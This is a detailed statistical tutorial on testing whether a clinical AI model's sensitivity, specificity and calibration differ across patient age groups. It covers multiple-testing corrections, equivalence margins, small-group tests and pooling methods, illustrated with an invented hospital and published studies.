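Checking whether two groups' confidence intervals overlap is a common but poor way to test for a gap between them. The intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), but the gap becomes significant when it exceeds 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is always smaller. With equal standard errors, the overlap rule requires a gap 41% larger than significance does, which corresponds to a p-value threshold of about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

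Suppose a model flags 170 of 200 events in one age band and 152 of 200 in another. The 95% Wilson intervals for sensitivity are 79% to 89% and 70% to 81%. They overlap, yet the p-value for the gap is 0.02. Someone relying on the overlap would dismiss a statistically significant 9-point gap.

Confidence intervals that do not overlap indicate a significant gap between two age groups, but the gap can also be significant when the intervals overlap. Reporting a confidence interval for the gap itself lets readers judge its significance directly.

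### Chance gaps between the best and worst bands

The calculations so far are for two age bands chosen in advance. Reports often highlight the gap between the best and worst of several bands, and chance alone will produce such a gap. The table shows the average gap between the highest and lowest observed sensitivity when the true sensitivity is 85% in every band.

| Number of bands | 40 events in each | 200 events in each |
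|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 3 | 10 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 8 points |

With five bands of 40 events, a model that performs equally well in every band will therefore show a gap of about 13 points, slightly more than the gap that worries the hospital. An analyst who picked the best and worst bands and applied the ordinary test would find a "significant" gap about 29% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 22 points or more only one time in twenty.

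Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that most measures used to summarize gaps between groups, including the difference and ratio between the best and worst groups, tend to overstate the true gaps, especially when some groups are small. Software packages for checking models use several of these measures, often without any estimate of uncertainty.

The exaggeration can be calculated exactly for one measure, the variance between groups. On average, the observed variance exceeds the true variance by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so an analyst can subtract that mean. In the hospital's table, the four sensitivities have a variance of 29 squared percentage points, of which chance should account for about 24. The remaining 5 correspond to a typical difference of little more than 2 points between an age band's true sensitivity and the average.

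Bootstrapping alone does not solve the problem, because resampling adds more chance variation to that already in the sample. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both sources of variation. In census data on income, gaps between groups were significant with the uncorrected methods but not with the corrected one.

### Corrections for multiple tests

The more comparisons a report makes, the more likely one is to be significant by chance. Four measures in each of four age bands make 16 tests. If the model were equally accurate in every band and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 56%. Tests on the same patients are usually correlated, which lowers this chance somewhat.

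The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The hospital's four age bands form six pairs, so each p-value would have to be below 0.0083. The hospital's p-value of 0.052 narrowly misses the original threshold but is far above the corrected one.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. A study with 250 events in each age band has 80% power to detect a difference between 85% and 75% in a single test, but only about 56% after correction for six tests. Restoring 80% power takes about 380 events in each band for six tests and about 470 for 20.

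Holm's method recovers some of the power lost to the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never detects fewer gaps.

Neither method accounts for overlap between groups. Adu Bonsu compared two models' predictions for intensive care patients in 158 groups, many of which shared patients, such as men with a cardiac diagnosis and people aged 80 and over with a cardiac diagnosis. He used the Romano–Wolf procedure, which resamples the patients (2,000 times in his study) to measure how correlated the tests are, and corrects only as much as that correlation requires.

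When screening many groups, some analysts accept a few false alarms and control their share instead. The Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged gaps below a chosen level, such as 5%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this type of control to flag groups, and its false flagging rate stayed below 5% in simulations. This approach suits a first pass, after which someone investigates each flagged group, but it is less suited to a verdict on a single age band because the 5% applies to the list as a whole.

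Correcting for multiple comparisons matters little when the gap and the groups are both large. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model of death within 30 days on 9,806 intensive care stays. The model's AUROC was 0.853 at ages 80 and over and 0.955 at ages 18 to 49. The researchers call their subgroup results exploratory and did not adjust for the number of comparisons, but the gap is more than seven standard errors wide and would remain significant after any correction. It could still come from differences in case mix between the age groups, which a significance test cannot rule out.

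### Choosing comparisons in advance

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the analyst counts every comparison that could have been reported. The hospital's p-value is 0.052 when it compares the over-80s with patients aged 65 to 79, 0.15 with those aged 50 to 64, 0.26 with those aged 18 to 49, and 0.06 with all younger patients together. Merging the two oldest age bands would hide the gap.

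Before seeing any results, the analyst writes down the age bands, the measure, the threshold, the reference group and the test, and labels anything added later as exploratory. This prespecification prevents the analyst from choosing, perhaps without meaning to, whichever comparison suits the hospital.

Prespecification also preserves power, because a single planned comparison needs no correction for multiple testing. A hospital worried about missed deterioration in older patients could prespecify the sensitivity gap between the over-80s and younger patients as its one main comparison. Watson and colleagues advise choosing the measure by the harm that errors cause. They prioritize sensitivity where a missed case is worse, and specificity and positive predictive value where unnecessary follow-up is the main burden.

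Each age band should be compared with the patients outside it. The hospital's overall sensitivity of 85% includes the oldest band's 40 events, so comparing the band with that figure gives a gap of 10 points instead of 11. The difference is small here but grows with the band's share of the events.

Specifying groups in advance does not ensure that they contain enough patients. All 158 of Adu Bonsu's groups were prespecified, but only 57 of the 156 for which he could calculate a required size were large enough. Three quarters of the groups defined by one characteristic were large enough, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. If a plan lists every combination of age, sex and diagnosis, most of its comparisons will have too few patients.

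### Subgroups found by searching the data

Comparing prespecified age bands may miss the patients for whom a model fails. Failures might cluster among frail women on one ward, or in images from one machine. Some analysts therefore use software to search for groups in which the model performs poorly.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for performance gaps in a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They used 223,228 images, of which 22,281 formed the test set. Gaps between groups defined by recorded patient characteristics were modest. Sensitivity was 0.51 in patients under 60 and 0.45 in older patients, and it ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across all the recorded groups. Software that clustered similar images found 15 groups, and the model's sensitivity in these ranged from 0.10 to 0.98.

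Part of that range arises because the software used the model's own predictions to form the groups. The group with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02 consisted of images the model had marked positive. Any group selected this way will have almost no missed cases and many false alarms. The group's AUROC of 0.67, against about 0.85 overall, is better evidence of a weakness, although images with similar predictions are also harder to rank.

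Other groups were easier to interpret. Several consisted largely of images taken from a particular angle or showing support devices such as tubes. Some groups had no explanation in the recorded data, so a hospital could not describe those patients to warn its staff about them.

Searching also multiplies comparisons, since the software may try thousands of groupings before reporting the worst. Suppose five age bands have 40 events each and the true sensitivity is 85% in all of them. The band with the lowest observed sensitivity will average about 78%, but the same band will average 85% in new patients. A finding from a search should therefore be treated as a hypothesis until someone tests it on patients not used in the search. That test concerns one group chosen in advance, so it needs no correction for the many groups the software tried.

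An analyst with only one dataset can search for gaps in half of it and test them in the other half, but this greatly reduces power. With 100 events at ages 65 to 79 and 20 at 80 and over, the hospital's minimum detectable gap would rise from about 17 points to about 24. Future admissions would make a better test set if the hospital could wait for them.

Some methods of searching for groups with unusual errors need fewer patients than others. In simulations with 500 people, *FairTree* (2026) found that a fluctuation test kept high power when the smaller group made up only a fifth of the sample. A permutation test, which shuffles the data to see what chance would produce, had low power at every group size.

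Rankings of subgroups are less stable than they appear. When Adu Bonsu compared his ranking by vulnerability in one set of patients with the size of the gaps in another, the correlation was practically zero (0.03). He was measuring disagreement between two models rather than gaps between age groups, but the same problem arises whenever many small groups are ranked by a noisy estimate. His top-ranked group, cardiac patients aged 80 and over, was also one of the groups too small for adequate power.

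### Groups too small for any test

The formulas for gaps can fail badly in very small groups, as can the simple interval for a single proportion. Adu Bonsu simulated groups of 25 patients for whom the two models were equally accurate, and his procedure gave a false positive in 61% of them, compared with the 29% predicted by the large-sample formula. The formula was closer to the simulations at about 200 patients.

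Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose the test according to the size of the group. Their main measure is the difference between the share of a group that receives a favourable decision and the share of everyone else who does. They count favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the ordinary large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a neutral assumption about the four proportions, updates it with the data and simulates the range of gaps that remain plausible. They report a violation if that range excludes zero.

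One study compared a new size-adaptive test with a common rule that flags any gap above 10 points, using records of criminal defendants and census data. It divided each dataset at random 20 times. The fixed rule flagged one small group in about half of the divisions, while the size-adaptive test gave the same answer every time. In one large group, the fixed rule missed a gap that the size-adaptive test detected.

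Ferrara and colleagues also calculate a resolution limit, the smallest disparity that a test can detect in a group of a given size. If the model decides against half of the whole population, a group of 10 needs at least nine unfavourable decisions to show a disadvantage. If it decides against 90%, no group smaller than 35 can show one, even if every member receives an unfavourable decision. They call the region below this limit the "no-power" zone.

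The same reasoning applies to sensitivity, counting only patients who had the event. If we treat the hospital's 85% as a known standard, a model tested on 40 events would have to miss at least 12, giving a sensitivity of 70% or less, before an exact test at the usual level found it worse. Showing that the model was better would take at least 23 events in an age band, and with exactly 23 the model would have to flag all of them.

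A size-adaptive test prevents false alarms in small groups, but it does not protect patients in those groups from undetected performance gaps. If a group is too small for the test to detect any violation, the result is still "no significant violation", which readers may take to mean that the model has no gap there. Reports should identify groups below this resolution limit and give no verdict on them.

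### Verdicts that depend on computer settings

Some audits replace the significance test with a pass mark, such as a gap of no more than 5 points, so a small change in the results can turn a pass into a failure. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested how easily this happens when the model, records and threshold stay the same and only the computer's arithmetic changes. Companies often run models with fewer digits of numerical precision because it is faster and cheaper.

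Researchers used public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission among patients with diabetes. For each model, they calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates and compared it with a pass mark of 5 points. Changing only how the computer rounded numbers altered a few decisions, but it didn't change whether any model passed under their planned tests. The settings that companies use to save computing power altered more decisions.

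| Models | Verdicts changed where the 95% interval contained the pass mark | Verdicts changed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model and two conventional models | 6 of 17 | 0 of 43 |
| Larger language model | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Zhang and Chu made the first split after seeing the results but fixed the rule for the second in advance. The pattern has exceptions. One verdict changed at a different decision threshold even though its interval, from 6.5 to 8.1 points, excluded the pass mark, and one equivalence verdict also did not fit. Verdicts near the pass mark change most easily and are also the most likely to have an interval that contains it, so uncertainty may not be what causes verdicts to change.

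Even so, the interval is a useful warning. With a pass mark of 10 points, the hospital's model would fail because its gap is 12. If it had flagged one more of the 40 oldest patients, the gap would have been 9.5 points and the model would have passed. The pass mark is well inside the interval of −2 to 26, so Zhang and Chu would call the verdict unsettled whether the estimate was above or below the mark.

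## What larger groups cannot fix, and when a group is too large

An age group can reach its maximum useful size for three reasons. There may be no more patients of that age to test. The group may already be so much larger than its comparison group that adding patients barely improves the comparison. Or both groups may be so large that a significance test detects gaps too small to matter. Some developers also shrink their large groups so that every age band has the same number of patients.

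### The supply of very old patients

If the invented hospital had unlimited younger patients but only n events at age 80 and over, its minimum detectable gap would be

2.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 85% and n at 40, the hospital has a good chance of detecting only gaps of 16 percentage points or more. A smaller gap could go undetected on the wards for years.

The hospital in Rome where Covino and colleagues tested early warning scores is far larger, with an emergency department that receives about 75,000 visits a year and serves an area of 1.8 million people. Yet in ten years the study found only 1,233 patients aged 80 or over who died or entered intensive care within 24 hours, about 123 a year. About a quarter of them were 89 or older.

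Pooling data from several hospitals raises the limit on how many deaths an age group can include. *Very old patients admitted to intensive care in Australia and New Zealand* used registry data for 2000 to 2005 from 57 intensive care units. Of the 15,640 patients aged 80 or over, 24% died in hospital. That is about 3,750 deaths, or 11 per unit per year, so an average unit would need about nine years to reach 100.

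Even a whole territory's records provide limited data at extreme ages. *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100* (Mak, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used Hong Kong's public hospital records, which cover more than 80% of the territory's hospital admissions. The study found 9,718 people who had reached 100 and had usable records, of whom 2,492 died within a year. It used most of those deaths to build the models, leaving 709 for testing. Only 508 of the 2,915 people in the test set were men.

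The table applies the formula to these numbers, as if each dataset served to test a model with a sensitivity of about 85%.

| Patients | Events | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Invented hospital, 80 and over | 40 | 16 points |
| Rome, one year, 80 and over | 123 | 9 points |
| Rome, ten years, 89 and over | about 310 | 6 points |
| Hong Kong test set, age 100 | 709 | 4 points |
| Rome, ten years, 80 and over | 1,233 | 3 points |
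| Australia and New Zealand, six years, 80 and over | about 3,750 | 1.6 points |

Collecting data over a longer period or from more places has drawbacks. Records from ten years ago reflect the medical practice of that time, although Covino and colleagues report that the criteria for intensive care stayed the same throughout their study. If the very old patients come mostly from certain hospitals, an apparent gap between age groups may be a gap between hospitals.

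Which gaps an audit reports depends largely on the smallest gap each comparison can detect. In the simulated audit by Roy and colleagues, the correlation between the size of a gap and the number of diseases in which it was significant was only 0.56 across 15 patient characteristics. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap that the comparison could detect. A list of significant gaps therefore partly reflects which characteristics had large enough groups.

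### More patients in the larger group

Most of the uncertainty in the gap comes from the oldest band, so adding patients aged 65 to 79 soon stops helping. In the table, the oldest band stays at 40 events.

| Events at ages 65–79 | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 40 | 22 points |
| 100 | 19 points |
| 200 (the hospital now) | 17 points |
| 400 | 17 points |
| 2,000 | 16 points |
| Unlimited | 16 points |

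Ten more events among patients aged 80 and over would reduce the standard error of the gap as much as an unlimited number among patients aged 65 to 79. The squared standard error is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events in the younger and older groups. That sum is now 1/200 + 1/40 = 0.03. It would fall to 0.025 with either unlimited events in the younger group or 50 events in the older group. At the hospital's event rate, ten more events would require about 63 more patients aged 80 and over.

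In general, once the larger group has four times as many events as the smaller one, adding more to the larger one can reduce the standard error of the gap by only about a tenth. The hospital's larger group already has five times as many. The extra events do no harm, and they make the estimate for the younger band more precise.

### Groups large enough to detect trivial gaps

With 50,000 events in each of two groups and a sensitivity of about 85%, the minimum detectable gap is 0.6 points, or six more missed patients in every thousand who deteriorate. Gaps this small in specificity can be detected in much smaller studies. The smallest age band in the validation of eCARTv5, the commercial ward alarm, had more than 230,000 admissions. Two groups with that many non-events would show a significant difference in specificity even if the true gap were only 0.2 points.

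At such sizes, nearly every comparison is statistically significant, because two groups of real patients are almost never exactly alike. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, object to significance tests in audits partly for this reason. They reanalysed the prices of 34 car insurers in Illinois to see whether any rating factor was a proxy for race. They found a statistically significant signal for all 34, but it was large enough to meet their threshold for importance for only 16.

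When a trivial gap is statistically significant, it makes more sense to decide how large a gap would matter and test against that than to shrink the groups until the gap is no longer significant. Shrinking the groups reduces precision and keeps the wrong test.

### Equivalence tests

Unlike a significance test, which assumes there is no gap, an equivalence test assumes the gap is at least as large as a **margin**, the largest difference people will tolerate. The model passes only if the data rule out a gap that large. Drug regulators adopted the method to judge whether two versions of a medicine act alike.

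The standard procedure, set out in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, uses two tests, each at the 5% level, to check whether the gap is above the lower margin and below the upper margin. The groups count as equivalent only if both tests are significant. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% on each side, matching the two one-sided tests.

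Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. The model passes if the interval is entirely inside the margins and fails if it is entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is insufficient information, which does not count as a pass. The next table applies this rule with a margin of 5 points. The first row is the invented hospital's result, and the others are hypothetical.

| Events in the two groups | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Verdict with a 5-point margin |
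|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 40 | 12 points | 0 to 24 | No | Insufficient information |
| 900 and 900 | 1 point | −2 to 4 | No | Pass |
| 900 and 900 | 9 points | 6 to 12 | Yes | Fail |
| 50,000 and 50,000 | 1 point | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | Pass |

A significance test gives the same result for the first two rows, and researchers often mistake that result for proof of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s, 59 of which claimed that two treatments were equivalent because a test had found no significant difference.

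Passing takes a lot of patients. Power here means the probability that a model with no gap will pass. If the true sensitivity is p in both groups and the margin is d, each group needs

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)²/d²

events for 80% power. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.28 leaves a 10% chance of failing on each side, or 20% altogether. At a sensitivity of 85% and a margin of 5 points, n is about 870. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* prints a stricter version with 1.96 in place of 1.645, which would raise the number to about 1,070.

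These figures assume that the model works equally well in both groups. If its sensitivity were 85% in one and 83% in the other, only 3 points of the margin would be left, and each group would need about 1,850 events. A hospital that only wants to know whether the model is worse for older patients can drop one of the two tests. If the model works equally well in both groups, this lowers the number of events needed in each from 870 to about 630.

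At its present mix of ages, the invented hospital would need 13 times its current data, or about 520 events in the oldest band and 2,600 at ages 65 to 79. Even with unlimited younger patients, it would need at least about 440 events in the oldest band.

Equivalence tests also give developers a reason to enrol more very old patients, because a model cannot pass with too few of them. Significance tests give them little reason to do so, because a small group rarely produces a significant gap. Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini (2023) similarly argue in *Logistic Regression Equivalence* that fixing a tolerance in advance rewards accuracy. They compare models fitted separately to two populations, testing in turn whether the coefficients, the individual predictions and the overall accuracy are close enough. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026) takes a similar approach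 to drug trials, testing whether a treatment's effects in different subgroups stay within a clinically chosen margin. The conventional test for a difference between subgroups cannot establish this.

### Justifying a margin

The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin, and it is easy to choose a generous one. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) reports a test of the company's own software, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or pass the request to a human reviewer. The margin, set in advance, was 5 percentage points. The software disagreed with nurse reviewers in 5.8% of cases for patients aged 22 to 50 and 6.3% for those aged 51 and over. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 0.7 points, well inside the margin.

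Error rates of 6% in one group and nearly 11% in the other would also have been within the 5-point margin, though most people would call that a serious disparity. Selvaraj and colleagues describe the margin as the smallest difference that matters in this kind of work, but do not show how they chose it. Their result for age would hold even with a 2-point margin, so the loose margin did not affect it. The margin mattered more for race, where they had only 920 cases. The unadjusted interval just fitted inside it, but the intervals adjusted for other factors did not, and they rightly called the evidence inconclusive. A single group for everyone over 50 also cannot show how well a model performs for people over 80.

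*Superiority and non-inferiority*, which covers the design of drug trials, equates the margin with the smallest clinically important difference, which researchers can find by asking clinicians and patients. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* warns that their answers may vary widely, and that some patients or doctors may care about differences smaller than the margin. Researchers should therefore state and justify the margin before the study begins.

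*Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for deciding how many errors a diagnostic test may make. Researchers work out what happens to patients after each kind of error, estimate how common the condition is, and ask how many missed cases and false alarms would be acceptable among 100 patients. In a survey about bacterial throat infections, 67 of 84 paediatricians said they would accept missing no more than 5% of infections. Doctors who rule out a blood clot in the lung without a scan commonly accept a 3% risk of a clot in the next three months, because that is the failure rate after a negative result on an older, invasive test.

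These are minimum standards for a test, and a hospital would have to convert them into a tolerable gap. It might start from the number of patients harmed. Among 1,000 of the invented hospital's patients aged 80 and over, 160 deteriorate, so each 5-point drop in sensitivity means eight more missed patients. Suppose that one miss in ten leads to a death that an alert would have prevented, and that the hospital's safety committee will accept no more than one such extra death per 2,000 older patients. The hospital could then tolerate five extra misses per 1,000 patients. That is 5 of the 160 events, or a margin of about 3 percentage points.

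An equivalence test with that margin needs about 2,240 events in each group, or 1,120 in the oldest band if younger patients are unlimited. Even the hospital in Rome would take nine years to collect those. A committee in this position would do better to keep the margin and report that it has too little information than to widen the margin until its data suffice, because the number of available patients has no bearing on how many missed deteriorations are acceptable.

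The same 5-point gap in sensitivity would mean only one more missed patient per 1,000 admitted at ages 18 to 49, where 2% deteriorate, so a committee could reasonably set a different margin for each comparison. It also needs a margin for specificity. Korevaar and colleagues point out that moving the threshold can produce any desired sensitivity. A hospital that closed the gap this way might cause far more false alarms among its older patients.

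### Capped and balanced test sets

A developer may balance a test set by randomly discarding patients from the larger age bands until every band is the same size, which makes the results table look fair. The next table shows what the invented hospital would get by capping each band at 250 patients, the size of the oldest band, or at 40 events. It assumes that the sensitivity in each band does not change.

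| | All data | 250 patients per band | 40 events per band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,850 | 1,000 | about 3,240 |
| Events | 400 | about 91 | 160 |
| Events at ages 18–49 | 40 | about 5 | 40 |
| Events at 80 and over | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 6.8% | 9.1% | 4.9% |
| Overall sensitivity | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| Minimum detectable gap, 65–79 and 80 and over | 17 points | 24 points | 22 points |

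Neither cap adds information about the hospital's oldest patients, whose interval still runs from 60% to 86%, and both make the gap harder to detect. Balancing by patients also leaves the youngest band with about five events, so the test set is useless for estimating sensitivity in that band even though every band has the same number of patients.

The overall figures change because the capped data no longer resemble the hospital's wards. Very old patients account for a tenth of the events on the wards but a quarter when each band has 40 events, so the model's lower sensitivity among them reduces overall sensitivity. Positive predictive value can rise, because the capped set has proportionally more events. If specificity were 90% at every age, 38% of all flagged patients would deteriorate in the full data, but 45% with 250 patients per band. The capped data would therefore overstate how often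 the alarm is right on the wards. Riley and colleagues ask researchers to ensure that validation data match the target population in case mix and outcome risk, but capping deliberately changes both.

Weighting can correct the averages. If the hospital multiplies each band's sensitivity by its real share of events (10%, 30%, 50% and 10%) and adds the results, the total returns to 85%. But weighting does not recover the lost precision. With 40 events per band, the 95% interval around the reweighted figure is about ±6.4 points, compared with ±3.5 for the full data.

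Survey weights can also change the result of an audit. Zhang and Chu found that weighting census data to represent the whole population changed 4 of 96 verdicts. In one audit of a language model that predicted whether people had a job, the gap in error rates between men and women was 5.2 points without weights, above the limit of 5, and 3.5 points with them.

Discarding patients at random adds more chance variation. If the hospital randomly kept 40 of its 200 events at ages 65 to 79, the sensitivity in that band would fall between about 78% and 95% in most draws. The gap from the oldest band could then look like 3 points or 20, depending on which patients the software kept. An analyst who ran the draw several times could choose which result to report.

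Limiting the size of a large group is easier to justify before the data are collected, when each extra patient costs money. Riley and colleagues note that rules of thumb can make a study needlessly large as well as too small. If a specialist has to review every record to decide whether the patient deteriorated, the hospital could reasonably stop reviewing patients aged 65 to 79 once that group had about four times as many events as the over-80s. It would still need to record how many patients of each age it admitted to weight the overall results correctly.

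## Ways to get usable results from small age groups

The hypothetical hospital has 40 events among its oldest patients, so it can either borrow information from its other patients or find more very old ones. Borrowing takes almost no extra work, but the result depends on how similar the age groups are. Finding more patients takes time, and the added patients may come from places where the model performs differently.

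### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines a small group's own data with data from other groups. In the simplest version, the analyst adds imaginary patients to the real ones. The hospital's model flagged 310 of the 360 events under age 80, or 86%. Suppose the hospital decides that this should count as much as 40 extra events at age 80 and over, of which the model flagged 34. The pooled sensitivity is then

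(30 + 34) / (40 + 40) = 64/80 = 80%

Statisticians call the 34 of 40 a prior because it describes what the hospital believed before looking at the oldest band. Using it narrows the 95% interval from 60–86% to about 71–88%. The narrower, Bayesian interval has a 95% chance of containing the true sensitivity only if the prior is reasonable.

The pooled estimate varies less, because one more missed patient lowers it by 1.25 percentage points instead of 2.5. Pooling also halves the gap between the oldest band's estimate and 85%, whether or not the gap is real. The table shows the chance of an investigation if the hospital investigates whenever the estimate for the oldest band is below 80%.

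| True sensitivity at 80 and over | Using the plain estimate | Using the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (no shortfall) | 14% | 3% |
| 75% (real shortfall) | 70% | 42% |

Pooling prevents most of the false alarms, but the hospital would then miss a real ten-point shortfall, which the safety check is meant to find, more than half the time.

The method also assumes that the hospital had no reason to expect worse results in the oldest band. That is doubtful for age, because four of the five warning scores tested in Rome became less accurate as patients got older. A prior centred on 85% is therefore probably too high for the oldest band.

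### How much to pool

The hospital chose to make its prior worth 40 events, but it could let the data decide. In the empirical Bayes method, the weight on a band's own result is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the squared standard error of the band's estimate, and τ² is the variance of the true sensitivities between bands. If the bands differ little more than chance would produce, τ² is small and the method pulls the estimates for small bands strongly towards the average. The older James–Stein method instead pulls every band's estimate by the same fraction.

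*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for both. The table applies them to the hospital's four age bands.

| Method | Weight on the oldest band's own 40 events | Estimated sensitivity at 80 and over |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 100% | 75% |
| James–Stein | 74% | 78% |
| Prior worth 40 events | 50% | 80% |
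| Empirical Bayes | 11% | 84% |
| Complete pooling | 0% | 85% |

Empirical Bayes nearly removes the estimated gap. It estimates that true sensitivities typically differ by only about two points between bands, so it gives the other bands' data as much weight as about 320 events. But the two-point estimate comes from just four bands and is little better than a guess. Anyone who reports a pooled estimate should also report the unpooled one and the weight used in pooling.

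Drug trials have the same difficulty estimating treatment effects in small subgroups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) distinguishes one-way methods, which pool information across the subgroups of one characteristic at a time, from global methods, which fit all the characteristics in one model. For the ward alarm, a one-way analysis would pool information across the four age bands, while a global analysis would also use sex and diagnosis, so it could attribute part of the oldest band's shortfall to the illnesses common in that band.

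### Model-based estimates

Sensitivity depends only on whether each event's score reached the threshold, not on how far above or below it the score was. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, use the scores themselves to fit a second model, the evaluation model, which describes how the first model's scores are distributed among events and non-events in each group. They then simulate many scores from the evaluation model and calculate AUROC or other measures from these.

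Suppose the scores of the hospital's patients aged 80 and over who had the event follow a bell curve whose average is 0.67 standard deviations above the threshold. About 75% of the curve is then above the threshold, which gives the same sensitivity as before. The margin of error falls from about ±13 points to ±11 without data from other age bands, because the calculation uses the exact scores rather than only whether each one is above the threshold. The smaller margin is valid only if the scores do follow a bell curve.

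The evaluation model can also use data from other groups to estimate the result for a small one. It might give each age band, sex and ethnic group its own effect on the score, so that data on all women help to estimate the result for women over 80. Miller and colleagues tested this on simulated patients and on 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes, where an AI model predicted readmission. They treated results from all the admissions as the truth and tried to recover them from samples of 5,000. The model-based estimates were often closer to the truth than estimates from each group's data alone, and the improvement was largest for the smallest groups.

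A wrong evaluation model can give worse estimates than using no model. When accuracy in the simulated data depended on combinations of characteristics, estimates from an evaluation model that ignored combinations had a much larger error in AUROC than the plain estimates. Miller and colleagues therefore check how well the evaluation model predicts scores it has not seen, and use the plain estimates if it does badly. This check is least reliable for the small age bands where the hospital most needs it, because a band with 40 events has few scores to test against.

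Pooling also makes gaps harder to measure because the estimates for two bands share data. Their errors are therefore not independent, and the usual standard error for a gap doesn't apply. Miller and colleagues did not solve this problem or test measures of calibration.

Herlihy and colleagues later compared methods on the same diabetes records. They divided patients into 32 groups by race, sex and four age bands, the oldest being 80 to 99. A test set of 5,000 patients included 620 women in that band, but only six of them were Hispanic. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients.

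Structured regression treats each group's plain estimate as a data point and predicts it from the group's age, race, sex and average health. A penalty shrinks any effect that the data do not support. The model also gives each group its own effect, so it can preserve a truly unusual result in a large group.

Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were about equally accurate, and all three were much more accurate than plain estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. They also beat Miller and colleagues' method, whose intervals were the narrowest but missed the true value too often. Structured regression gave reliable intervals that were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. At best, that would help the hospital as much as having 62 events instead of 40, which is still far fewer than it needs to detect a ten-point gap.

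The comparison measured average error across groups, and shrinkage does well by that standard because most groups are close to average. Average error doesn't show how well shrinkage works for a single group that a hospital has reason to worry about. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in the share of readmissions that the model missed, but they conclude that the samples were too small to tell whether the share varied.

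Adu Bonsu also uses empirical Bayes in a 2026 study of intensive care patients, and he treats shrinkage as an interim measure, which seems right. When his audit marks a group as high priority, he recommends that the hospital collect more data, use the shrunken estimate for the time being, or restrict the model's use.

### Age as a continuous variable

Instead of dividing patients into age bands, an analyst can estimate accuracy as a smooth curve over age:

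1. For sensitivity, take only the events and mark each one as flagged or missed.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts "flagged" from age, using a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces.
3. Do the same with the non-events for specificity.
4. For calibration, take all patients and predict the outcome from the model's own risk plus an age curve. If the model is right on average at every age, that curve is flat at zero.

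AUROC needs another step, because no single patient has an AUROC. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* describes a common approach, which fits one regression on age to the scores of events and another to those of non-events. If both sets of scores follow bell curves at each age, then

AUROC at age x = Φ((μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores of events and non-events at that age, σ₁ and σ₀ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the area under the standard bell curve. With standard deviations of 1, if the averages are 1.5 apart at age 60 and 1.0 apart at 85, AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.76.

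Modelling age as a curve also removes the need to choose a cut-off. *Evaluation of large language models in percutaneous coronary intervention decision-making* tested AI advice on whether to open patients' narrowed heart arteries, and compared AUROC in younger and older patients at a series of age cut-offs. After Holm's correction, the difference was significant only at 73, 75 and 76. A single test with age as a curve gave a p-value of 0.00089, which is strong evidence that the link between score and decision changes with age, but the test does not give the size of the gap in any group.

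An earlier method, from *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), reduced the curve to one number, the change in error rates per year of age. A value of 0.01 means a change of 10.5% per decade, and 0.02 means 22.1%. The number captures only a steady trend, so a model that failed equally often in the youngest and oldest patients could score zero even if its error rate differed at the ages in between.

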